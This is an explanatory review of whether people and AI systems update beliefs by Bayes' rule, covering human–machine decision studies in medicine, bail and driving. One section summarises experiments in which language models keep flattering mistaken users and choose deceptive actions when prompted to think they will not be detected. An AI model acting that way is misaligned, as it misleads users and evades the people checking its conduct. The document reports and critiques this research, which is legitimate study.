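People underuse good advice even in a simple task with no shared evidence. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, showed people images made of blue and orange dots and asked which colour was more common. The majority colour had a 52% share on average, so it was hard to identify. In half of the test trials, an automated aid gave its answer first. The researchers told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time, and participants learned after every trial whether their own answer was correct.

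Three experiments, with 40, 37 and 36 participants, gave nearly the same result. Averaged over the two colours, people were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. They would have done even better by copying the aid's answer every time.

Participants could have done even better by combining their own judgement well with the aid's. The aid's errors were independent of theirs, so they could treat the two judgements as separate evidence. Someone who is right 84% of the time alone does best by requiring much stronger evidence to disagree with the aid than to agree with it, and would then be right about 95% of the time. Participants leaned towards the aid's answer, but less than this strategy requires.

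In the first and third experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. Participants could have raised their accuracy to about 96% by combining this number optimally with their own impression. They could have gained some of this benefit simply by following the aid when its number was high and relying on their own judgement when it was low. But they did no better than participants in the second experiment, who saw only the aid's answer. The third experiment also awarded points for correct answers, which made no clear difference.

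The participants came from a university and practised for only 100 trials, so trained operators might do better. The participants also had no outside facts, so the experiments do not show how well people recognise a real broken leg. The experiments do support Meehl's warning that people disagree with a reliable aid too often.

### A rational operator with one wrong belief

Better reasoning would not remove all of these problems. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) simulates a doctor who updates perfectly by Bayes' rule after seeing a prediction of how long a patient will live. The prediction comes from a model trained on earlier patients, but it does not include information about how those patients were treated. A short predicted survival may be a reason to treat the new patient more aggressively if the earlier patients had little treatment, or a reason to avoid further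 suffering if they had the heaviest treatment available.

A simplified version of their simulation shows how this can go wrong. A patient would live 4 months without treatment, and each unit of a drug adds one month. Earlier patients like this one received 12 units on average, so the model correctly predicts 16 months. The doctor chooses between 10 and 20 units and gives the higher dose only if it adds more than 5 months.

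Suppose the doctor starts with the right estimate of the drug's effect but is wrongly certain that earlier patients received 30 units. Without the prediction, the doctor expects the higher dose to add 10 months and gives it, and the patient lives 24 months. With the prediction, the doctor reasons that 30 units added only 12 months, so 10 more units would add 4. The doctor gives the lower dose, and the patient lives 14 months. The patient loses 10 months even though the prediction is accurate and the doctor makes no error in reasoning. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because the doctor's beliefs about earlier treatment are wrong.

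The same prediction can also correct a mistake. If the doctor knows earlier patients received 12 units but wrongly thinks each unit adds only 0.3 months, the prediction of 16 months reveals the true effect, and the doctor switches to the higher dose. In the full simulations, predictions also improved decisions when the doctor was wrong only about the drug's effect, but they could make decisions worse when the doctor was wrong about past treatment.

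These results cover a single prediction in a simple linear model, so they do not show how often such harm occurs in practice, or whether a doctor would discover the mistake after many patients. They still give designers a reason to tell operators how the people in the training data were treated. Nyberg and colleagues also suggest asking future users what they believe about the training data, simulating their decisions with and without the predictions, and correcting any belief that leads to worse outcomes. This check assumes that users update roughly by Bayes' rule, which researchers would still have to confirm for real doctors.

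## Whether today's AI systems update by Bayes' rule

Researchers programmed the simulated doctor in the last section to update by Bayes' rule. In the museum robots' filters, too, an engineer can read the prior and the likelihood in the code and check the arithmetic. The best-known AI systems today have no prior or likelihood written in their code. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and some robots and drones use networks trained end to end to turn sensor readings directly into actions. If such a network has anything like a posterior, researchers must infer it from the network's outputs or internal activity. The theorems about Bayesian updating apply to the network only if what researchers find behaves like a posterior.

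It is hard to tell from an AI system's actions alone whether it updates by Bayes' rule. Sun, Wu and Du (2025), in *Human AI Metacognitive Alignment in Agent-Based Drone Simulation*, studied a drone that had learned by trial and error to fly through a simulated Manhattan in strong wind. They combined the wind and the distance to buildings into one score, weighted to match the drone's sharp turns. The score changed an average of about 1.55 seconds before the turns, which they interpret as time spent accumulating evidence. To estimate how often the drone's belief changed without a turn, they asked people to say aloud when their own beliefs changed, and assumed that the drone was similar. But a drone that reacted directly to the wind after a short delay could produce the same record, so the study doesn't show whether the drone updates by Bayes' rule.

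Language models are easier to test because they give a probability to every possible next piece of text.

### Why a language model might be Bayesian

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, with no change to the network. Many researchers had argued that it approximates Bayesian inference, according to *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024).

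The argument starts from the training data, which come from many different sources, such as authors, topics and tasks. A network that has read the first $n$ items of a text doesn't know which source $H$ produced it. The best forecast of the next item is an average over the sources, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = \sum_H P(x_{n+1} \mid H, x_{1:n})\,P(H \mid x_{1:n}).$$

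Training scores the network by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next item. The forecast with the best expected score is the Bayesian one, which averages the predictions of the possible sources of the data, weighted by their posterior probabilities. A perfectly trained network would therefore make Bayesian forecasts, even though nobody gave it a prior or a likelihood.

Suppose a network trains on endless records of coin tosses, half from coins that land heads 45% of the time and half from coins that land heads 90% of the time. Its best forecasts are exactly those of the earlier coin system. Given tosses from a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, it would become nearly certain that the rate was 45%, as that system did. If the argument is right, a language model can also have a misspecified model, with hypotheses that come from its training data.

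Real networks are not perfectly trained, and developers usually train them further to follow instructions, which changes their forecasts. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out whether these networks come close to following Bayes' rule.

### The martingale test

Doob's convergence theorem relies on the fact that a Bayesian expects its own probabilities to stay the same on average. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The coin system, for example, starts with a forecast of 67.5% for heads. A head would raise the forecast to 75%, and a tail would lower it to about 51.9%. Weighted by the system's own probabilities, these average

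$$0.675 \times 0.75 + 0.325 \times 0.519 \approx 0.675.$$

The test doesn't require the researcher to know the truth, because the weights are the system's own probabilities. For the same reason, passing doesn't show that a system learns well. A Bayesian with a badly misspecified model passes, and so does a system that forecasts 50% whatever the evidence. A system that fails is not Bayesian, provided the order of the data carries no information.

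Falck and colleagues applied the test to Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model a series of observations, had it continue the series many times, and checked whether the average of the generated values drifted. For comparison, they did the same with an explicit Bayesian model.

Given 50 coin tosses in the prompt, most models passed when they generated 25 more, but GPT-4 often failed. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 tosses. In the main comparison with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records that listed a symptom and a disease.

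The researchers give the example of a company that has results for half the patients in a drug trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model fails the test, its forecast for a patient can depend on whether it fills in that patient's result first or last, even though the order is arbitrary.

Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. That holds for exact Bayesian inference in these tasks, but some models came close to it on short series of coin flips. Small errors can build up over a long series. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps.

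The models in that study are now several generations old. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The researchers asked each model to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. A model's own answers add no information about the question, so its average forecast should stay the same. On one question shown in detail, Llama's forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

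The settled forecasts were sometimes less accurate. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% of the time when the researchers used its settled forecasts. Starting the prompt with five answers that the model had given separately reduced the drift and restored accuracy to 78%. But the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was then about 20 percentage points, compared with 11 when it was asked once. Combining the five answers with extra training against drift cut the gap to about 7 points. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but does not guarantee calibration. A model is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

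### Reasoning that strengthens the first opinion

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their stated confidence can change along the way. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's initial confidence predicts the direction of these changes. They fitted the line

$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b + \beta_0 + \text{error},$$

where $b$ is the current belief and $\Delta b$ is the next change. A positive $\beta_1$ means that high beliefs tend to rise compared with low ones, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.10, beliefs of 70% and 30% move apart by an average of 4 percentage points per step.

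The tests covered GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two versions of Llama 4. The models forecast events, discussed contested opinions from an online forum, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. When they reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.10 for opinions and 0.09 for papers. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. But when two copies of a model debated a forecast, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

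Another language model read the reasoning and estimated the beliefs. Random mistakes in its estimates would push the score below zero, the opposite of the observed result, because an estimate that happens to be too high will probably be followed by a lower one. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the same score to AI agents, uses the agents' earlier beliefs to correct for this kind of noise.

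More seriously, a positive score doesn't always mean bad reasoning. Suppose a model initially gives 70% to events that happen 90% of the time, and 30% to events that happen 10% of the time. If its reasoning corrects both figures, the high one rises and the low one falls, so the score is positive even though the reasoning helped. This seems unlikely to explain the forecasting results, because scores further from zero tended to go with less accurate forecasts. But He and colleagues did not establish the same link for paper decisions, and the contested opinions have no correct answers. They also studied only how beliefs change during a model's own reasoning, not how they change in response to new evidence from outside.

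### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Developers can train a language model on the answers of a system that updates by Bayes' rule. Linlu Qiu and colleagues did this for a task in which an assistant recommends flights. In each of five rounds, the assistant picks one of three flights for a traveller and then learns which one the traveller prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, price and number of stops. The traveller gives each feature a fixed weight, which the assistant has to infer.

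An explicit Bayesian assistant can solve this task by keeping a posterior over the weights. Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to imitate the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, and another to predict the traveller's actual choices. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, compared the two, mainly using Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The copy trained to imitate the Bayesian assistant agreed with it 84% of the time, and the other copy 69%. The original model did little better than the 33% expected by chance.

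This comparison favours the copy trained on the assistant's answers, because the comparison measures agreement with the assistant rather than with the traveller. But that copy's mistakes suggest that it learned more than a list of answers. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to the assistant's last choice. The other copy's averages were 48% and 26%. A plausible reason is that the traveller's early choices depend on preferences that the evidence has not yet revealed, while the assistant's recommendations depend only on the evidence.

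Tsvilodub and colleagues also looked for beliefs inside the networks by training linear formulas to estimate the assistant's posterior from a network's internal activity. The estimates were more accurate for the copy that imitated the assistant, with a KL divergence of 0.25 after four rounds, compared with 0.40 for the other copy. When they transferred these beliefs to the other copy, its recommendations became more Bayesian, though not as Bayesian as the first copy's. This is better evidence of Bayesian updating than behaviour alone, because changing the apparent belief changed the recommendations.

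The evidence that the skill transfers is much weaker. Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the order of the evidence, which made no significant difference to either copy. They also replaced some of the traveller's choices with random ones. Agreement with the assistant held up with one random choice but fell with three. All of these tests use the flight task, so they cannot show whether the model would update correctly about something else, such as a faulty machine.

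Imitating the explicit assistant also copies the limits of its model. If a traveller cares about the airline, or changes their mind halfway through, none of the assistant's hypotheses fits, and a language model that imitated the assistant perfectly would make the same errors.

### Sycophancy as a self-confirming belief

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a misspecified model can explain several well-known faults of language models, including sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Its theory uses Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which a system's actions produce data that support the beliefs that led to those actions, and extends it to behaviour that never settles.

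In the theory, a system can agree with a mistaken user or correct them, and it wants approval. Its model has only one parameter, $\theta$. It assumes that agreement wins approval with probability $\theta$ and honesty with probability $1-\theta$, so it cannot represent a world in which users usually approve of both. If the true approval rates are $p_S$ for sycophancy and $p_H$ for honesty, and the system agrees in a share $\pi$ of rounds, the closest hypothesis is

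$$\theta^* = \pi p_S + (1-\pi)(1-p_H).$$

Suppose users approve of honesty 90% of the time and agreement 80% of the time. A system that always agrees settles on $\theta = 0.8$, an estimate that implies honesty would win approval only 20% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. A system that is always honest settles on $\theta = 0.1$ and stays honest. In this theory, honesty is the only lasting behaviour if users approve of it more than half the time and approve of agreement less than half the time. The same equations apply to hallucination if confident falsehood replaces agreement and accuracy replaces honesty.

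Xu and colleagues tested six models: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They varied both approval rates over a grid of 100 combinations and ran each combination ten times, with 50 rounds per run. The models' weights stayed fixed, and each prompt included the results of the last ten rounds. The researchers measured how often the models chose sycophancy and how often they switched.

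| Approval rates | Prediction of the theory | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty high, agreement low | Always honest | Almost always honest |
| Honesty low, agreement high | Always sycophantic | Almost always sycophantic |
| Both high | Either behaviour can last | Varied widely between runs |
| Both low | Keeps switching | Switched most often |

The results fit the theory well, but they would also fit a system whose model is correct. Suppose such a system estimates the two approval rates separately from the last ten rounds, assumes 50% for an action with no recent record, and takes the action with the higher estimate. If both true rates are high, it will usually stay with whichever action it tries first. If both are low, it will keep switching, because its estimate for an action returns to 50% once the bad results are more than ten rounds old. It behaves this way because it explores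 too little and has a short memory.

Asking the models for forecasts could distinguish between these explanations. If a model has seen only agreement, which was approved 80% of the time, Xu and colleagues' theory implies that it should forecast a 20% approval rate for honesty. A system that estimates the two rates separately would forecast about 50%.

### Deception and the meaning of "structural"

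In a second experiment, an honest action always earned 10 points, while a deceptive one earned 100 if it succeeded and lost 100 if it was detected. Deception therefore had the higher expected score only if the chance of detection was below 45%. Xu and colleagues varied the true chance from 0% to 100% and used prompt instructions to make the models overconfident, pessimistic or unsure about the risk.

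The overconfident models deceived almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain. The pessimistic models almost never did, even when there was no risk. Models with mixed instructions deceived less as the risk rose, but often did not stop completely once the risk passed 45%. The researchers conclude that these failures are structural, and that developers should shape a system's beliefs as well as its rewards.

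The experiment doesn't support the word "structural", because the same network was reckless, cautious or in between depending on its instructions. The cause was therefore the prompt, not a fixed limit on what the network could represent. The models may have followed the instructions instead of learning from the results. The experiments also rely on the assumption, backed by citations to earlier theory, that in-context learning is Bayesian, although Falck and colleagues had found clear departures from Bayesian updating. And because the weights never changed, neither experiment tests whether sycophancy or deception arises this way during training.

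The experiments do support the narrower claim that instructions can make current models ignore repeated evidence of failure, and that raising the penalty for a bad action may not help if the system never acts on the results. The pessimistic models also gave up 90 points per round when there was no risk of detection. Giving up those points is a good result if the forbidden action is deception, but the same pessimism about a harmless action would only waste opportunities.

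### What roughly Bayesian systems can still guarantee

A system doesn't have to be exactly Bayesian to benefit from evidence. In the original alarm example, a system whose probabilities were off by up to 9 percentage points would still choose correctly in both cases, because the correct figures of 27% and 0.2% are each further than that from the 10% break-even point. More generally, by the earlier bound on regret, if the model is correct and the system's probability for every event is within $\varepsilon$ of the correct posterior, the system's choice loses at most $2\varepsilon$ times the difference between the best and worst outcomes. Free evidence therefore still helps on average if it is worth more than this maximum loss to an exact Bayesian.

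A system can more easily lose its protection against sure losses. Suppose its forecast of an event rises from 60% to 70% on average just because the system answers the same question several times. A bookmaker could pay the system $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, then sell the ticket back for an average of $70. Unlike a Dutch book, this doesn't guarantee a profit on each ticket, but the profit over many tickets is predictable.

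The system converges on the truth only if the errors in its updates are smaller than the evidence. In the earlier example with false-alarm rates of 5% and 30%, each normal run typically multiplies the odds of the true 30% rate by about 1.4. If the system's multiplier is always too small by a factor of 1.2, the odds still grow by a factor of about 1.15 per run, and the system finds the truth more slowly. If it is always too small by a factor of 1.5, the odds shrink, and more data make the system more confident of the wrong rate.

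A system that approximately follows Bayes' rule is not necessarily well calibrated, so developers have to measure its calibration on the kind of decision it will make. They also need to test it over as many steps as the system will take in use, since the models that Falck and colleagues tested did better on short series than on long ones. Memory also limits learning, because a language model with fixed weights and only the last ten rounds in its prompt can never learn from more than ten rounds, however well it updates on them.

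## How machines and human operators compare in practice

Developers have to measure how well a system decides, whether or not it follows Bayes' rule. Often the most useful measure is a comparison with the operator it might replace. Most well-known comparisons favour the machine, but their designs differ widely, and several support a narrower claim than their headline figures suggest.

### What a fair comparison needs

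Four conditions matter most:

- The machine and the operator decide the same cases, or cases that somebody has divided between them at random.
- Both have the same information, if the aim is to find out which of them reasons better. If the aim is to find out who should do the job, each should have whatever it would have at work.
- Researchers learn how every case turned out, whoever decided it and whatever they decided.
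- The cases include the rare ones in which a mistake would do great harm.

The two versions of the second condition can give opposite results. A machine may be better than a doctor at reading files, while the doctor, who can also examine the patients, is better at treating them.

A test of ordinary size may not contain any rare events. In an invented example, a machine makes mistakes in 2% of ordinary cases and an operator in 5%, and each mistake carries a loss of 1. One case in 2,000 is unusual, and a mistake there carries a loss of 200. The machine gets every unusual case wrong, and the operator gets half of them wrong. A test of 500 cases has a 78% chance of including no unusual case, and in such a test the machine would typically make about 10 mistakes and the operator about 25. Over the long run, though, the average loss per case is 0.12 for the machine and 0.10 for the operator.

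### Human likelihoods, combined by machine

In the early 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards proposed dividing the work of Bayesian updating between people and a computer. The people would judge how strongly each piece of evidence favoured one hypothesis over another, and the computer would combine their judgements by Bayes' rule. He had military warning systems in mind, and his design included an experienced commander who could veto the computer's conclusions if they were plainly absurd.

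*Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) describes the largest test. Thirty-four students learned the history of an imaginary world set in 1975, then worked through 18 sequences of 60 intelligence reports, comparing each of five possible kinds of war with continued peace. One group judged only how much more probable each report was under war than under peace, and a computer combined their judgments. The other three groups combined the same reports in their heads and gave their conclusions as odds, as probabilities or as a fair price for insurance against war. Everyone started from odds of 5 to 1 in favour of peace. The table shows the odds of war that each of the other three groups typically reached when the computer's calculation had reached the figure on the left.

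| Computer | People giving odds | People giving probabilities | People pricing insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 4.0 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 19 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 to 1 | 1 to 1.7 | 1 to 1.3 | 1 to 1.9 |
| 1 to 99 | 1 to 11.9 | 1 to 7.7 | 1 to 6.6 |

The groups agreed closely about which way the evidence pointed, but the computer revised its probabilities much more in response. Edwards called this greater efficiency. However, the scenarios were set in an imaginary world and had no true answers, so the experiment shows that the computer was more certain but doesn't show that it was more accurate.

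The computer also had an advantage because it treated the reports as independent, and the experimenters had written them to be nearly unrelated. Edwards accepted that this near-independence was the least realistic feature of the experiment. On a logarithmic scale, the three unaided groups revised their estimates 27% to 42% as much as the computer did, as if they had used a learning rate between 0.27 and 0.42. If the reports had partly repeated each other, such a rate might have been about right.

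People underreact to evidence in simple tasks with a known answer. In an experiment by Edwards and Lawrence Phillips, people watched poker chips being drawn from a bag that was either 60% blue or 60% red. After 25 more blue chips than red have been drawn, the probability that the bag is mostly blue is above 99.99%, but people typically put it between 80% and 90%. But in a 1963 study that Edwards also cites, which used a complicated bombing problem, combining people's likelihood estimates by machine did slightly worse than asking people for the answer directly.

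Schum, Goldstein and Southard (1965), in *The Influence of Experience and Input Information Fidelity Upon Posterior Probability Estimation*, invented an enemy so that they would know its real plan. Four trained evaluators studied 25 kinds of data about each enemy operation and assigned a probability to each of eight possible plans. They also estimated how probable each observation would be under each plan, and a computer combined these estimates using a version of Bayes' rule that allowed for uncertain observations.

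In the first experiment, the computer's first choice was correct in 387 of 716 judgements (54%) and the evaluators' in 339 (47%). Both did far better than the one in eight expected from guessing. At first the evaluators gave the true plan a lower probability than the computer did, but from about the fifteenth of the thirty sessions their probabilities were similar. Some evaluators improved by using more of the data, but near the end two were still ignoring at least eight of the 25 kinds of data.

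In the second experiment, with three of the same evaluators and one new one, the computer had no overall advantage. It was right 400 times out of 720, and the evaluators were right 406 times. Schum and colleagues had expected the computer to do better than the evaluators as they degraded the simulated sensors. With the worst sensors, the computer was right 136 times out of 240 and the evaluators 121 times, but the change in the gap as the sensors got worse could easily have been due to chance.

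These experiments come close to an ideal test of reasoning, since the machine and the operators had the same cases and information and the researchers knew every answer. They support using a machine to combine evidence when operators are new to a task. Operators with long practice and regular feedback caught up, although few real operators learn the right answer after every session. Neither experiment tested what would happen if the enemy adopted a ninth plan, and Edwards wrote that his own system could evaluate hypotheses but not invent them.

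### Formulas against clinicians

Paul Meehl's 1954 book, the source of the broken-leg example, also reviewed about twenty studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of a simple formula. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

Later reviews covered many more studies. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that the mechanical method was almost always at least as good as human judgement. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues of studies on health and behaviour, found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians were substantially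 better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, neither was clearly better.

Grove and Meehl counted only eight studies that favoured the clinicians, and attributed them to chance and to the clinicians having more data than the formula. This explanation is reasonable if the question is who combines the same data better. But when a hospital is deciding whether to replace its clinicians, the comparison should count their extra data as an advantage. Extra data does not always help, however. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when the data included interviews.

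This is the broadest evidence that machines predict at least as well as people on average, because it covers a large number of studies from many fields. It is weaker evidence for Bayes' rule, because most of the formulas were regressions or scoring tables. It is also weaker evidence about how machines perform in unusual cases, which are too few to affect an average much.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

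In the studies discussed so far, either the answer to each case was known or the same answers were missing for both the machine and the human operator. In many real decisions, the operator's choice determines which answers become known. A judge deciding bail, for example, learns whether released defendants return to court, but not whether jailed defendants would have.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. Half of them behave in court in a way that worries the judge, and 40% of these would fail to return if released, compared with 10% of the others. The judge jails the worrying half and releases the rest. In the resulting data, released defendants with this record fail to return 10% of the time. An algorithm trained on that data would predict ten failures among all 100 defendants and recommend releasing them, but 25 would fail to return.

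In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published a way round this problem, using several hundred thousand cases from New York City. Courts there assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. Imagine a lenient judge who releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict judge who releases 80. The test has three steps:

1. Take the 90 people whom the lenient judge released. Their outcomes are all known.
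2. Let the algorithm jail the ten of them that it rates as the highest risks.
3. Count the failures among the remaining 80, and compare them with the failures among the 80 whom the strict judge released.

The two judges' caseloads are alike on average, and the algorithm never releases anyone whose outcome is missing. The algorithm did better than the strict judges in this test, which shows that it was better at choosing whom to jail next. But it chose from a group that a lenient judge had already screened, so the test does not show that it could work without a judge.

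The study's best-known estimates are that the algorithm could have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed 41.9% fewer people with no more failures to appear. Both require releasing some people whom the judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved from released defendants with similar records. Those estimates could be too optimistic if the judges had private information, as in the invented example. The results also come from a simulation on old cases, and the judges may have had legitimate aims besides preventing failures to appear.

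One of their results does not require estimating missing outcomes. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear. If the judges had private information about these defendants, it was not good enough to identify those who would return to court.

In 2023, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang reported on judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. They also used differences between judges to deal with the missing outcomes. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did better. Ignoring every override would therefore have improved decisions on average, but it would also have lost the judgement of the 10% who improved on the algorithm. The theorem on autonomy advantage has a similar implication for unreliable operators, but only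 if the machine models its operator correctly. In this court, that would have required a different model for each judge.

### People and machines together

Operators usually work with a machine instead of competing with it. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured how people and an AI system performed alone and together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

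The average combines gains and losses that depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Adding the AI improved people's results by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better, but adding people lowered the AI's results by 0.54 when the AI was better. One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when to trust advice about it. Combinations also tended to perform worse than the better of the two alone in tasks that required a decision, and did better in tasks such as writing, where people and AI produced something together.

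Part of the average loss may come from comparing the combination of people and AI with whichever scored higher alone. Suppose that people and the AI are equally good, and that each score is an average over 50 independent results. The higher score will then exceed their true ability by about 0.08 standard deviations on average, simply because it is the higher one. A combination exactly as good as either would therefore appear slightly worse. This could account for some of the 0.23 but probably not most of it, and the effect would be small where one side was far better than the other.

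The experiments met the first and third conditions well, since the researchers chose the tasks and could score every answer. Few gave people facts that the AI lacked, although access to such facts is the main reason for keeping an operator. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so most of the AI systems are now old. The result supports a warning that adding a human to a better machine often makes its decisions worse, but the size of the loss may differ with current systems and with trained operators.

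### A trial in breast screening

A randomised trial can satisfy the conditions on both cases and outcomes. The Swedish MASAI trial, led by the radiologist Kristina Lång, is the largest such trial in breast screening. It divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other, an AI system rated each mammogram's risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the mammograms rated highest, and one read the rest.

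Results published in 2025 show that radiologists with the AI system found 338 cancers, or 6.4 per thousand women, compared with 262, or 5.0 per thousand, for radiologists without it. Those with the system did 44% fewer readings and had almost the same rate of false alarms.

Finding more cancers is not necessarily better, because some would never have caused harm. So the trial also followed the women for two years and counted the cancers found between screenings, which can be observed regardless of who read the mammogram. According to results published in January 2026, there were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that the new procedure was not worse.

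The researchers also report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. These percentages count every cancer found, so the one for AI would have been higher even if all 76 additional cancers had been harmless. Fifty-three of them were invasive, so they were probably not all harmless, but we cannot tell from this how many lives adding AI will save.

The trial is strong evidence that the new procedure was at least as good on average, with less work, for women like those in the trial. A radiologist read each mammogram and made the final decision, so the result is not evidence that AI should read mammograms alone. The trial also took place in one region of Sweden with experienced radiologists, so a hospital with other equipment or patients would have to check whether the result holds there.

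### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, showed the need for such checks. Hundreds of American hospitals used the alarm, which relied on a model from the software company Epic. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. About 7% of the patients had sepsis.

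The researchers measured how often the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. A random score would do so 50% of the time. Epic had reported figures between 76% and 83%, but the figure in Michigan was 63%. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alarm for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and an alarm roughly doubled the odds that a patient had it.

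The alarm identified 183 patients with sepsis to whom the doctors had not given antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis patients. A good response to the alarm might have helped these patients. For each of them, the alarm flagged about 37 others, some of whom had sepsis that the doctors were already treating. A hospital might still find this worthwhile, since sepsis kills quickly, but it could not have calculated the trade-off from the developer's figures.

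The study shows that a model's good results on one dataset can be a poor guide to its results on another. It covered one hospital and one version of the model, so it is not evidence that clinical models usually fail when they are used in a new setting. It also shows why the same-cases condition is useful, because the researchers could examine what the alarm added to decisions that doctors had already made about the same patients.

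### Driverless cars and the average driver

Driverless taxis provide the largest current comparison between machines and people doing a dangerous job. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, reports that by June 2026 its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed analysis by Waymo, covers the company's first 56.7 million rider-only miles. Its human benchmark comes from state mileage figures and police-reported crashes, matched to Waymo's vehicle type, road types and operating areas. Compared with that benchmark, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

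In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, published an independent study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same four cities. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

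Crash reports for automated cars and human drivers were difficult to compare because companies must report many bumps that a human driver would ignore, while human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes. IIHS researchers therefore read the reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have taken to the police. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars. Of the crashes they kept, 64 involved a Waymo car with no driver.

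At the human rate, those 50 million miles would have produced about 200 such crashes. The difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 136 Waymo crashes, which seems unlikely. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%.

Waymo's advantage was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, its rate was 4% higher. A city considering driverless taxis should not assume it will get the average. The result also does not cover other companies, because only Waymo published its driverless mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. A company with a bad record has less reason to volunteer that figure.

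Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects to using the average human driver as the benchmark, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and because public transport is much safer than either human-driven or automated cars. The benchmark should depend on the decision. The average driver is the right comparison if a robotaxi replaces a trip that an average driver would have made, but not if it replaces a professional driver or a bus. Waymo has also compared its software with a simulated human who is sober and always watching the road. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, that simulated driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and the software avoided 75%, but both figures come from Waymo's own simulations.

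Streetsblog also points out that crash counts leave out other harms, such as blocking emergency vehicles or passing stopped school buses, and that robotaxis spend much of their time driving empty. Crashes per mile can therefore make robotaxis look better than they are. If 40% of a robotaxi's miles were empty (an invented figure), the 68% reduction per mile would be a 47% reduction per mile with a passenger, compared with a private car that is never empty.

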